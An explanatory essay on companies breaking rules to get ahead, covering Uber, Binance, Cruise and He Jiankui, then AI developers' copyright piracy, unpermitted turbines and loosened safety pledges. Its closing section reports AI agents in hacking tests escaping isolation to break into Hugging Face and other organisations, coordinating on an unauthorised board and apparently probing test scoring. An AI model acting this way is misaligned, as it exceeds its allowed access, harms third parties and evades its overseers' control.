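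This finding supports Shleifer's suspicion that the technology bubble encouraged misleading accounts, and it concerns actual lawbreaking. But investors can also be optimistic about an industry whose technology hardly changes, such as housing. The study also points to weaker monitoring and short-term pay, which could encourage fraud even in a company with no close rivals. If fast-changing industries tend to attract optimistic investors, that optimism may lead to more fraud there, whether or not being first is worth more in those industries.

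New technology can also make rules harder to break. Before New York adopted computer-based tests, it measured exhaust gases at the tailpipe, and a dishonest mechanic could test a cleaner car instead. With the computer-based test, the substitute has to be the same make and model.

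## Do those who break rules to be first keep what they gain?

Competition made car inspectors more lenient and biologists less careful, but the studies of them provide little evidence about what individual rule-breakers kept in the end. The later history of four famous rule-breakers is public: the ride-hailing company Uber, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the robotaxi company Cruise and the Chinese biologist He Jiankui. Uber and Binance still have most of what they gained, but Cruise no longer runs taxis and He Jiankui went to prison.

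### Uber's race with the taxi laws

Uber's app matches passengers with nearby drivers, and the company takes a share of each fare. Most American cities required a special licence or medallion for every cab and issued very few. Barry and Pollman (2016), two law professors, report in a draft of *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* that the number of taxi medallions in New York City grew from about 12,000 to 13,000 in 75 years. Uber added almost 12,000 cars to the city's streets in four years.

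Uber argued that taxi laws didn't apply to it because it was a technology company that only brokered rides. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (Kang, 2024) describes how Uber and its rival Lyft skipped the medallions, minimum insurance and fingerprint checks that cities required for taxis. Hardly any new medallions were available, so a company that wanted to comply would have had to persuade each city to change its law first. Uber's head start was therefore as long as such a campaign would have taken.

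Pollman and Barry (2017) use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for going into a business whose plan depends heavily on changing the law. A company can do this without breaking the law. Tesla needed to sell its electric cars directly to customers, so it lobbied for new laws in the many states that prohibited this. Uber also lobbied for legal changes, but it started operating before it had won them.

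Uber also tried to become "too big to ban". In San Francisco and Los Angeles, it cut fares by 25% and made up the difference to its drivers. It lost money on these rides but gained people who would complain if politicians took the service away. Barry and Pollman quote a comment on Airbnb, a website for short-term home rentals, by Yishan Wong, a technology investor and former chief executive of Reddit. Wong predicted that debating, writing and enforcing new regulations would take longer than Airbnb needed to establish itself worldwide. He also thought that the officers of such a company ran little personal risk.

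In 2015, Uber's customers helped it fight a limit on its growth proposed by New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed passengers a 25-minute wait and sent them to a petition. It also offered free rides to a protest at City Hall, and officials received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped the plan. It capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018, but by then Uber was a normal part of life in New York.

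Fines did little to stop Uber and Lyft. Hughes writes in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law* that the companies paid about $4 million in fines in Miami-Dade County as a cost of doing business, and that both kept operating in Philadelphia in violation of an injunction. Both places later legalised them. The Netherlands did not legalise UberPop, Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, and Uber shut it down there.

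American corporate law forbids companies from choosing to break the law, even when doing so is profitable. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) points out that every state's corporate code allows companies to be chartered only for lawful activities. In influential opinions, courts have also said that directors may not choose to run a company illegally. But this general duty does little if nobody enforces it while the company is growing.

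Two smaller companies, Sidecar and Lyft, began selling rides with unlicensed drivers in San Francisco in 2012, before Uber did. In a policy paper the following April, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, complained that regulators were putting Uber at a disadvantage by letting these rivals operate, and announced that Uber would now compete with them. By his own account, this was a race to the bottom. But he had an interest in presenting Uber as reluctant, and according to a news report that Barry and Pollman cite, the company had already ignored a cease-and-desist demand from San Francisco's regulators. Being the first to break the rule didn't save Sidecar, which closed at the end of 2015.

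Uber now operates legally in most large American cities, but it was slow to become profitable and reported its first annual operating profit as a listed company only for 2023. Kalanick had to resign as chief executive in 2017, but later sold his shares for more than $2.5 billion. It is hard to say how much of Uber's success came from breaking the law. Passengers liked being able to order a car by phone, and they might have liked it just as much if Uber had waited for permission. But if Uber had waited and its competitors had not, Lyft or Sidecar might have taken the market.

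### The cars that inspectors couldn't book

Uber broke the taxi laws openly, advertising its rides to everyone, but it hid from the officials who were supposed to enforce them. A tool called Greyball identified certain users and cancelled their rides or showed them cars that didn't exist. According to OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, the *New York Times* reported that Uber first built Greyball to protect drivers and block users who broke its terms, and later adapted it to evade regulators.

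The best-documented use was in Portland, Oregon, where Uber operated illegally for two weeks in December 2014. The city began an investigation after the *New York Times* exposed the tool in March 2017, and the Portland Bureau of Transportation completed its *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) the next month. According to Fortune (2017), the city found that Uber had blocked 17 accounts, 16 of them government officials', and had denied 29 ride requests by enforcement officers.

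By then, Uber had been operating in Portland with the city's approval for about two years. The Drive's *Uber Used 'Greyball' Software to Evade 16 Government Officials, Portland Probe Finds* reports that the city imposed no fine or other penalty. The city had fined Uber in an earlier lobbying case, but the maximum fine was only $2,000. The U.S. Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation into Greyball, according to two unnamed sources in Fortune's *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* (2017). Portland's account is an official finding, and Uber acknowledged that the tool existed, but a reported investigation doesn't establish a crime.

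### Can breaking a bad rule improve it?

Some writers think that companies like Uber do the public a service. Thierer (2020) calls them "evasive entrepreneurs", innovators who don't always conform to legal or social norms and who use new technology to get around regulations or put pressure on the people who make them. He argues that established interests will fight to keep outdated rules and that legislatures seldom revise them unprompted, but that officials find it very hard to take away a useful new service once people have it. He would therefore tolerate, and often welcome, some of this disobedience.

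The Swedish economists Elert and Henrekson (2016) explain in *Status Quo Institutions and the Benefits of Institutional Deviations* how breaking a rule could reveal that it is a bad one. People can't see the businesses that a rule prevents. Before Uber, for example, New Yorkers couldn't know what services the limit on taxi medallions was preventing. Someone who ignores the rule shows people what they were missing and gives lawmakers a reason to reconsider it.

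Elert and Henrekson also cite the historian Joel Mokyr, who found that Britain moved towards a free market in the eighteenth century largely by ignoring and evading obsolete regulations without abolishing them. But Mokyr credits strong moral norms too, which kept most people from cheating each other even when they could have profited from it. So the British evidence supports breaking some laws in a society where people keep their promises, but it wouldn't justify breaking every rule that gets in the way.

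Research cited by Elert and Henrekson suggests that innovators keep only a small fraction of the benefits they create. If so, a rule-breaker's profits could be small compared with what customers gain. But Elert and Henrekson chose their examples to show that breaking rules can be beneficial. They didn't count how often it does good or harm, and they say that many breaches, including corruption, are harmful.

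Kang makes a more democratic case. He writes that taxi and hotel regulations protected existing companies from competition and that the public had little say in them. When Uber ignored the regulations, governments had to decide in public whether to enforce them. Voters didn't always take the company's side, and electric scooter companies that tried the same approach were less successful.

However, a company can use the same method against a good rule. It needs fast growth and satisfied customers, and it can have both while seriously harming other people. Barry and Pollman imagine a town considering letting a local company put more pollution into its river. The townspeople might support the company because most of the dirty water flows to other cities, whose residents can't vote in the town. Uber pushed for lower insurance cover and less rigorous background checks than regulators wanted. Passengers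 who enjoy a cheap ride may not think about insurance until there is a crash.

Legal reform can itself give the first mover an advantage, because even a change that improves the law may mostly help the company that asked for it. New Jersey's 2015 law on direct car sales applied only to zero-emission vehicle makers that the state had licensed before 2014, which essentially meant Tesla. Later companies with the same problem would have to lobby for their own laws.

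Hughes, a philosopher, objects to a company breaking a rule to compete, even when the company thinks the rule is unjust. Every business relies on the law to protect its property and expects competitors to respect that protection. The law also gives competitors a right to compete on the terms it sets. A taxi company that has paid for a medallion loses something it was legally entitled to if Uber competes without one. Hughes thinks it is unfair for Uber to demand that others respect its legal rights while it ignores theirs.

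Hughes doesn't think people must obey every law. He thinks breaking a segregation law was admirable, because nobody could reasonably defend such a law. But he argues that a business must obey a regulation if three conditions hold: the regulation has a reasonable defence made in good faith, the business could seek to change it through a democratic process, even a flawed one, and the business itself relies on substantial property rights. He has serious doubts about the fairness of Philadelphia's taxi regulations, but still concludes that Uber was wrong to operate there illegally.

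Tesla's experience seems to weaken one reply Thierer could make, that waiting for a flawed process may mean waiting forever. The established carmakers had failed for decades to change the laws on dealers, but Tesla won the right to sell directly in several states within about ten years. Dealers blocked it in others. A company with money and popular products can sometimes change a law without breaking it first, but it may have to accept a slower start. Uber had more to lose by waiting, because its rivals had already started.

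### Binance's fine and its founder's pardon

Binance opened in 2017 and became the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange within a year. American law requires a company that transmits money for customers in the United States to register with the Treasury, verify their identities and report suspicious transactions. Binance did little of this. For years, it let many customers trade after giving only an email address, which saved time with every new customer. It also kept valuable American customers after announcing that it would block them. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, told employees that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission", according to the Justice Department.

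In November 2023, about six years after it opened, Binance pleaded guilty to breaking anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws and to operating without the required registration. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, paid a $50 million fine and stepped down as chief executive. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, and in April 2024 a judge sentenced him to four months.

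The Justice Department put Binance's profit from its American customers at about $1.6 billion, and the company paid more than two and a half times that amount. Breaking the law therefore lost Binance money if only that profit is counted. But an exchange works better the more people trade on it, so the American customers also made Binance more attractive to everyone else. Merrick Garland, then the Attorney General, said that Binance had become the largest exchange partly because of its crimes. If he was right, the $1.6 billion leaves out a large part of the gain. Two years after its plea, Binance was still the largest exchange and Zhao was still its largest shareholder.

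President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. The White House described the case as part of the previous administration's "war on cryptocurrency". Critics pointed to business links between Binance and World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family helped found, but no court has found that these links led to the pardon. Zhao had already served his prison term, and the pardon didn't return the company's $4.3 billion. His conviction remains, but the pardon lifts legal restrictions that follow from it, which could make it easier for him to do business in the United States again.

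The guilty pleas establish what Binance and Zhao did about money laundering, but not whether they misled investors and mishandled customers' money, as the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in a separate lawsuit. The commission dropped that suit in May 2025, so no court ruled on those accusations.

### How Cruise lost its permit in three weeks

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and Cruise's main rival, Waymo, to charge passengers for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then began pulling over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

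Cruise had a legal duty to report the accident accurately. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later reported that employees had tried to play the full video to officials but had trouble with their internet connection. The employees knew about the dragging and didn't mention it. The firm found poor judgment and a hostile attitude to regulators, but said the evidence didn't establish an intent to deceive them.

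On October 24, 22 days after the accident and while this was still unsettled, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It did so partly because it considered the cars unsafe and partly because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned the following month.

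Cruise did not admit to federal prosecutors until November 2024 that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine, on top of earlier fines of $1.5 million from a federal safety regulator and $112,500 from a state commission. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

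These fines add up to about $2.1 million, which is trivial next to General Motors' investment. Losing the permits hurt Cruise more, because it could no longer carry passengers while Waymo continued to. The incomplete disclosure probably wasn't the only reason Cruise failed. The accident alone might have led to a suspension, and General Motors also blamed the cost of the business and growing competition. If Cruise hoped to keep its cars on the road by saying less, it gained only three weeks.

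### First, but without the credit

He Jiankui wanted a scientific first. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines prohibited starting a pregnancy with such embryos, and scientists broadly agreed that nobody should do it until researchers had settled the safety questions. Waiting would have taken years, and he might never have received permission.

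In December 2019, 13 months after the announcement, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, the court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and acted in pursuit of fame and profit. The court also found that a third gene-edited baby had been born.

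Within days, more than 100 Chinese scientists had condemned the work, and the organisers of the Hong Kong conference where he presented it had called it irresponsible. His university dismissed him. No journal published his paper about the twins. The *CRISPR Journal* also retracted an article on the ethics of gene editing that he had published with colleagues, because they hadn't disclosed his work on the babies.

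He Jiankui went back to research after his release in 2022. Nobody disputes that he was first, and he is far better known than he would have been if he had followed the rules. But the usual rewards for being first in science are publications, positions and prizes, which other scientists can refuse to give. Hill and Stein found that a structural biologist who publishes second still gets 44% of the citations for the pair of papers. He Jiankui, by contrast, has no published paper on the twins for others to cite.

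### Why two of them kept their gains

The table compares the four cases.

| | Uber | Binance | Cruise | He Jiankui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Taxi licensing laws | Laws on money laundering, registration and sanctions | Duty to report an accident accurately | Medical law, guidelines and a scientific norm |
| Time saved | Years of campaigning for new laws | Identity checks on each new customer | None at the start, but possibly a delay in losing its permits | Years of safety research and debate |
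| Gain | Passengers, drivers and eventually legal status | Largest exchange, with $1.6 billion in profit from Americans | Three more weeks on the road | First gene-edited babies, and fame |
| Sanction | Local fines and some bans | $4.3 billion, and four months in prison for its founder | Loss of permits and about $2.1 million in fines | Three years in prison, a fine and the loss of his post |
| Enforcement lag | Often longer than it took to become legal | About six years | 22 days for the permits, 13 months for the criminal fine | Days for his peers, 13 months for the court |
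| Position today | Legal in most large American cities | Still in business, with its founder pardoned | No longer runs robotaxis | Back in research |

California could stop Cruise at once because Cruise needed a permit, which the state could take away. Uber had no taxi licence to revoke, so officials had to catch its drivers one by one, which is why Greyball was so useful. Binance hadn't registered in the United States either, and it claimed to have no headquarters anywhere. Asking for permission therefore makes a company easier to punish, which discourages companies from asking. Regulators can reduce the advantage of not asking only if they can also quickly stop companies that have no permit.

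Popularity helped Uber more than the others. Millions of people used its service, and their votes mattered to the officials deciding whether it could operate. Cruise had few passengers by comparison, and San Francisco's fire department had complained about robotaxis obstructing its crews. He Jiankui had no customers who could lobby for him. Binance's users didn't save it from the fine, but by 2025 the cryptocurrency industry had become a major source of political donations, and the new administration was much friendlier to the industry.

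Support from voters doesn't protect a company from competitors with the right to sue, who, as Kang points out, have no reason to care how popular the company is. Uber escaped this danger because courts mostly dismissed the taxi companies' lawsuits. The music-sharing service Napster was popular too, but it went bankrupt after record companies sued it for copyright infringement and won an injunction. Aereo, which sent broadcast television over the internet, went bankrupt in 2014 after television companies won a similar case.

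Whether rule-breakers keep their gains also depends on who rewards them. He depended on other scientists for recognition, and they withheld it. Uber's money came from passengers and investors, who didn't need the approval of taxi companies. Uber's rivals were breaking the same laws, so they couldn't shame it into obeying them.

Four cases that differ in so many ways are too few to show how much each of these factors contributed. Cruise might have survived its suspension if robotaxis had been cheaper to run. He Jiankui might have received more credit if he had developed a treatment that patients urgently needed, but there were already safer ways to prevent the twins from catching HIV from their father.

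### The rule-breakers nobody remembers

People who argue that it is better to ask forgiveness than permission usually cite Uber rather than Sidecar. AIER's *Which makes the world go round, entrepreneurs or institutions?* warns against judging from such success stories, because many other ventures collapsed after conflicts with the law. It introduces a theory from *Made to be Broken* (Lucas, Fuller and Packard, 2022) about why the law stops some entrepreneurs and not others.

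Suppose 100 start-ups ignore a licensing law. Regulators or lawsuits close 90 of them within two years, and five more run out of money. Ten years later, most people have heard only of the remaining five, so breaking the law seems to have worked every time. A founder who copies them has a one-in-twenty chance of success, which could be lower than the chance for a start-up that obeyed the law.

Famous failures can mislead in the opposite direction, by making it seem that rule-breakers lose their gains more often than they do. Cruise and He are well known because they were caught, while a company that successfully hid a breach wouldn't appear in any list of cases. To find out how often rule-breakers keep their gains, researchers would need to follow every company that entered a market in a given year, including those that obeyed the law and those that closed. They would also have to detect breaches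 that regulators missed, as the studies of car inspections tried to do.

### Which breaches deserve a defence?

Openness is a good test because the defence of rule-breaking depends on it. Elert and Henrekson's argument works only if people can see what the rule was preventing, and Kang's works only if voters can judge the result. Uber's rides pass this test, but Greyball fails it, since the public learned nothing about taxi laws when Uber hid cars from inspectors. So do Binance, which concealed its American business, Cruise, which left the dragging out of its report, and He Jiankui, who announced his experiment only after the babies were born. But openness isn't enough by itself. Announcing the experiment in advance would have given others a chance to stop it, but wouldn't have made it safe.

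The defence is also weaker when the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Uber's passengers chose the service, but other road users didn't choose its lower insurance cover. Many taxi drivers had borrowed heavily to buy medallions that lost most of their value. Binance's weak checks helped criminals move money they had taken from other people. The woman under the Cruise car wasn't a passenger, and the twins in He's experiment couldn't consent.

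Finally, some breaches are much harder to undo than others. A government can still ban a taxi app, as the Netherlands did with UberPop, although this is much harder when the company has deliberately grown too big to ban. Nobody can reverse He's edits, and the girls could pass them on to their own children. Even Thierer, in the chapter *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation* (Thierer, 2020), accepts slowing or stopping a technology if those who want to do so can show that the harm is, for example, highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. An experiment on embryos meets at least one of these conditions, while taxi rides without a medallion arguably meet none.

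These tests help decide which breaches deserve tolerance, but they don't predict which ones will benefit the rule-breaker. Binance does badly on openness and on who bears the harm, but it is still in business. He Jiankui's experiment fails all three tests. It did expose a weak rule, though not in the way defenders of rule-breaking have in mind. China had guidelines against implanting gene-edited embryos but no criminal law specifically against it. Since March 2021, it has been a crime there, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

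## Have AI developers broken laws or dropped promises to keep up?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, compete for data, electricity and computing power as well as customers. Anthropic copied millions of books without paying for them, and xAI ran a power plant without air permits. Anthropic and OpenAI have also loosened their public safety promises, giving themselves more room to respond to rivals. But in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each held back some training or a new model.

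### Anthropic's pirated library

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, and books are especially useful. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites, though it could have bought them. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in 2024. In his June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup wrote that the company preferred to steal books to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a "legal/practice/business slog". So Anthropic seems to have broken the law at least partly to get a head start.

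American copyright law allows some copying without permission, called fair use. Judges ask, among other things, whether the copier turned the work into something new. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), Alsup found that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. He also approved of Anthropic later buying printed books in bulk, stripping off their bindings and scanning them. But he ruled that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving the pirated copies. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* explains that the company kept them in a "central library" and wouldn't necessarily use them all for training.

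The law therefore let Anthropic train on the books, as long as it got them lawfully. At an assumed price of $25 each, seven million books would have cost $175 million, plus the cost of scanning them. Piracy saved the company time as well as this expense, which was more than the $124 million it raised in its first large funding round in 2021.

A trial on damages was due to start in December 2025, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic could have owed hundreds of billions of dollars. It settled for $1.5 billion. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025, and his successor in the case, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on July 20, 2026. She rejected complaints that the sum was too small, saying they ignored the risks of a trial. The Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000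 for each of more than 482,000 books, and reports that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them.

About 350 authors opted out of the settlement, and some hope to win more in their own lawsuits. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026), but it keeps its models. No appeal court has ruled on the case, so other judges don't have to follow Alsup's ruling.

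Anthropic paid $3,000 a book, more than a hundred times what most of these books cost in a shop. On price alone, breaking the law was a bad deal, but Anthropic paid four or five years after the downloads, when it was a much larger company.

Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, so the $1.5 billion settlement would have been about eighteen months of revenue. By the company's own account, the run rate was over $5 billion that August, shortly before the settlement, and $1.5 billion was about 30% of a year's revenue. In May 2026, the run rate was over $47 billion, and the same amount was about 3%. The fine in the earlier calculations shrank in the same way, but here the drop from 30% to 3% took nine months.

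These percentages exaggerate how easily Anthropic could pay, because a run rate isn't profit, or even a year's actual revenue. AI developers spend enormous sums on computing, and $1.5 billion would have bought a lot of it. When Anthropic downloaded the books, nobody could have known how fast the company would grow or what a court would decide.

This evidence doesn't show that the pirated copies gave Anthropic its lead. Claude's success also depended on Anthropic's researchers, its computing power and how it used the text, and the company later bought and scanned millions of books legally. Meta also downloaded books from pirate libraries, according to the 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another authors' lawsuit. If several rivals took the same shortcut, it may have helped them all keep up without putting any of them ahead. Measuring how much the copies helped would require training a model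 without them and comparing it with one trained on them.

### Power plants on trailers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX, another of his companies, bought it in February 2026, and it is now called SpaceXAI. Its large data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, are called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. They need as much electricity as a city, and a power plant can take years to build. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* cites a report that buyers of some large gas turbines now wait more than five years. xAI avoided the wait by bringing in smaller turbines on trailers.

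xAI started at Colossus 1, where it ran up to 35 gas turbines. Local health officials accepted its argument that turbines staying less than a year needed no permit, according to E&E News' *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, disagreed, and in June 2025 its lawyers notified xAI that they intended to sue. BOOM's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits* reports that xAI was supposedly removing half of the turbines, but that a flight over the site that month showed 26 there, including three new ones. xAI eventually removed 20 of the 35 and got permits for the other 15.

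By then, xAI was building a second plant for Colossus 2, less than ten miles away in Southaven, Mississippi. On July 25, 2025, an xAI vice-president emailed the state's environmental regulator about the plan. The regulator replied four days later that the turbines needed no air permit because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, which made them "mobile" and "temporary." The first three were on site by August 1.

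According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed on April 14, the federal Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year. The company has to show by modelling that the air will still meet federal standards and install the best available pollution controls. The public can comment before the state decides. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines xAI had installed by December could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold. Nitrogen oxides cause smog and can aggravate asthma. The turbines could also emit 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

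Whether xAI needed a permit depends mainly on what "mobile" means. The NAACP argues that in the Clean Air Act the word refers to machines that work while moving, such as cars and trains, while xAI's turbines stood still on concrete pads. The plaintiffs say each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two lorry trailers end to end, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

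The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) partly addressed the question in January 2026 by creating a new category for temporary turbines, which can stay in place for up to 24 months (EPA, 2026). But it still classed them as stationary, which undermined xAI's argument. Clark Hill, another law firm, points out that the EPA also raised the possibility of treating such turbines as mobile in future, which would exempt them from this kind of permit. Companies have less reason to obey a rule that might soon disappear, as the pacing problem suggests.

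In March, Mississippi gave xAI a permit to generate its own power in Southaven, a week after an xAI official had discussed the project at the White House (Wittenberg, 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). The first trailer turbines had already been there for seven months when the state granted the permit.

### When the government takes the company's side

The number of turbines kept growing after the NAACP sued. In May, the NAACP asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop xAI from running the turbines while the case continued. The number reached 57 by June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and 69 by the end of July.

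In June, the Justice Department sided with xAI and asked to join the case and have it dismissed, in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*. The department argued that the lawsuit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). It also said that permits were Mississippi's responsibility and that the state had decided xAI didn't need one, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

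A sanction can lapse if the government comes to depend on the offender's product, and xAI became useful to the government in about a year. The government's argument was mostly about what xAI's product was for, rather than whether xAI had obeyed the law when it built the plant.

The argument failed, at least at first. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the case but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress wanted individuals to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the act, as Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports. On October 30, she also rejected xAI's own request for dismissal. She held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, so the exemption the state had relied on did not cover them.

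That ruling settles the central legal argument for now, but it isn't a judgment that xAI broke the law. At this stage, the court assumes the NAACP's allegations are true and decides only whether the case can proceed. The court had not yet ruled on the injunction, according to The Vanguard USA. Mississippi's regulator replied that it wasn't a party to the case and that the order didn't bind it. On November 30, the federal government asked for permission to appeal the October 19 decision, according to *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026).

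If the case lasts into the second half of 2027, the temporary turbines may be gone before a court can order them switched off. On July 30, the company said it had agreed with the state to remove all 69. Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* reports that removal would run from August 2026 to July 2027, while a permanent plant with a permit takes over. The state had exempted the turbines for up to 12 months, but gave some of them five more months because the permanent ones were late.

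The NAACP also wants fines, which the complaint says can reach $124,426 for each day of violation. If a court counted one violation a day from August 2025 to the end of July 2027, the maximum would be about $91 million. SpaceXAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven, so the fine would add less than half of one percent to the cost. A court could count several violations a day or fine the company less, but only the injunction could seriously slow the company down.

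In xAI's defence, it asked the regulator before installing the turbines and followed the answer, whereas Uber kept operating after officials told it to stop. xAI also says that local air still meets federal standards. The NAACP disputes this, citing several years of monitoring in which ozone exceeded the federal limit, although that problem began before the turbines arrived. But by the time xAI contacted Mississippi, it knew from the dispute over Colossus 1 that its reading of the law might be wrong. It could have applied for a permit anyway and started later. Instead it chose the faster route, which a regulator approved within four days.

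A newer dispute in Southaven looks more like an ordinary breach. State law requires a permit before construction, so that rain doesn't wash debris and chemicals into streams. At a meeting in July 2026, regulators learned that the company had already started building on about 30 acres without one, and they confirmed it on a visit the next day. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that the fine could reach $25,000 a day. The company told investors it might have to pay up to $6.1 million in total, or about 0.03% of its investment there. It says it is cooperating with the state to settle the matter.

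xAI's gain from the extra speed is harder to measure, and some of the benefit went to competitors. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use 300 megawatts of computing capacity at Colossus 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026), and Google has also signed an agreement for capacity. So a company that had obeyed every air-pollution law could still gain from a rival's shortcut by renting the rival's computing capacity.

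### A pledge to pause

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. These policies are promises, though some new laws on frontier AI limit how freely the companies can change them.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards for them, even if that meant pausing. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this pledge with a promise to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

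In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the others didn't, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would find it harder to do useful safety research. This is close to what Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts for a company that doesn't expect its rivals to follow.

Some critics accept the reasoning but worry about what it implies. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told *Time* that the change was more evidence that society isn't prepared for the risks. He was also concerned that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without triggering a warning.

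Another problem is that the condition for pausing may almost never be met. Leads on Epoch AI's index have been so short that a company can nearly always say it doesn't have a significant one. The pledge would then apply mainly after one company had already won the race, when pausing would hurt that company least. Anthropic also decides for itself how large its lead is and how dangerous its models are.

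Anthropic changed the policy openly, which is very different from secretly breaking it. Leaving in place a pledge it no longer intended to keep would also have misled people. But some people may have relied on the old version. An engineer, for example, may have turned down a job elsewhere because Anthropic had promised to pause. Anthropic's customers don't seem to have minded the change much, since its run rate was over $47 billion three months later. Perhaps few knew about the pledge, or they cared more about how well Claude worked.

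### Matching a careless rival

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with similar risks. In April 2025, the company added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

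The reasoning is that a safeguard may stop protecting people once a rival releases something equally dangerous. If OpenAI withholds a model because it could help people hack into hospitals, and another company then releases one that is just as good at hacking, criminals can use that one instead. OpenAI then protects hardly anyone by waiting, and it may lose customers.

But two dangerous models can be worse than one, because the second might be cheaper, easier to use or good at attacks that the first can't manage. And if every developer adopted the clause, one reckless release would give all the others a reason to lower their safeguards, and each could truthfully say it was still more careful than the company that started it. OpenAI's conditions, if followed, would stop this race to the bottom before everyone reached the lowest level.

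Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised a different change in the same update. He pointed out that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of some fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this off its list of changes. People can't hold a dropped promise against a company if they don't know it was dropped.

The adjustment clause permits OpenAI to lower its requirements, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has done so. Anthropic's change went further because it removed a commitment. Both documents show that competition can affect what a company is willing to promise. The two companies have planned for what a rival might do, whereas people in the experiments described earlier responded to what a rival had just done.

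### When the AI systems did the breaking in

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

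METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

Anthropic had similar incidents. According to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations since April, during tests it had set up incorrectly. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

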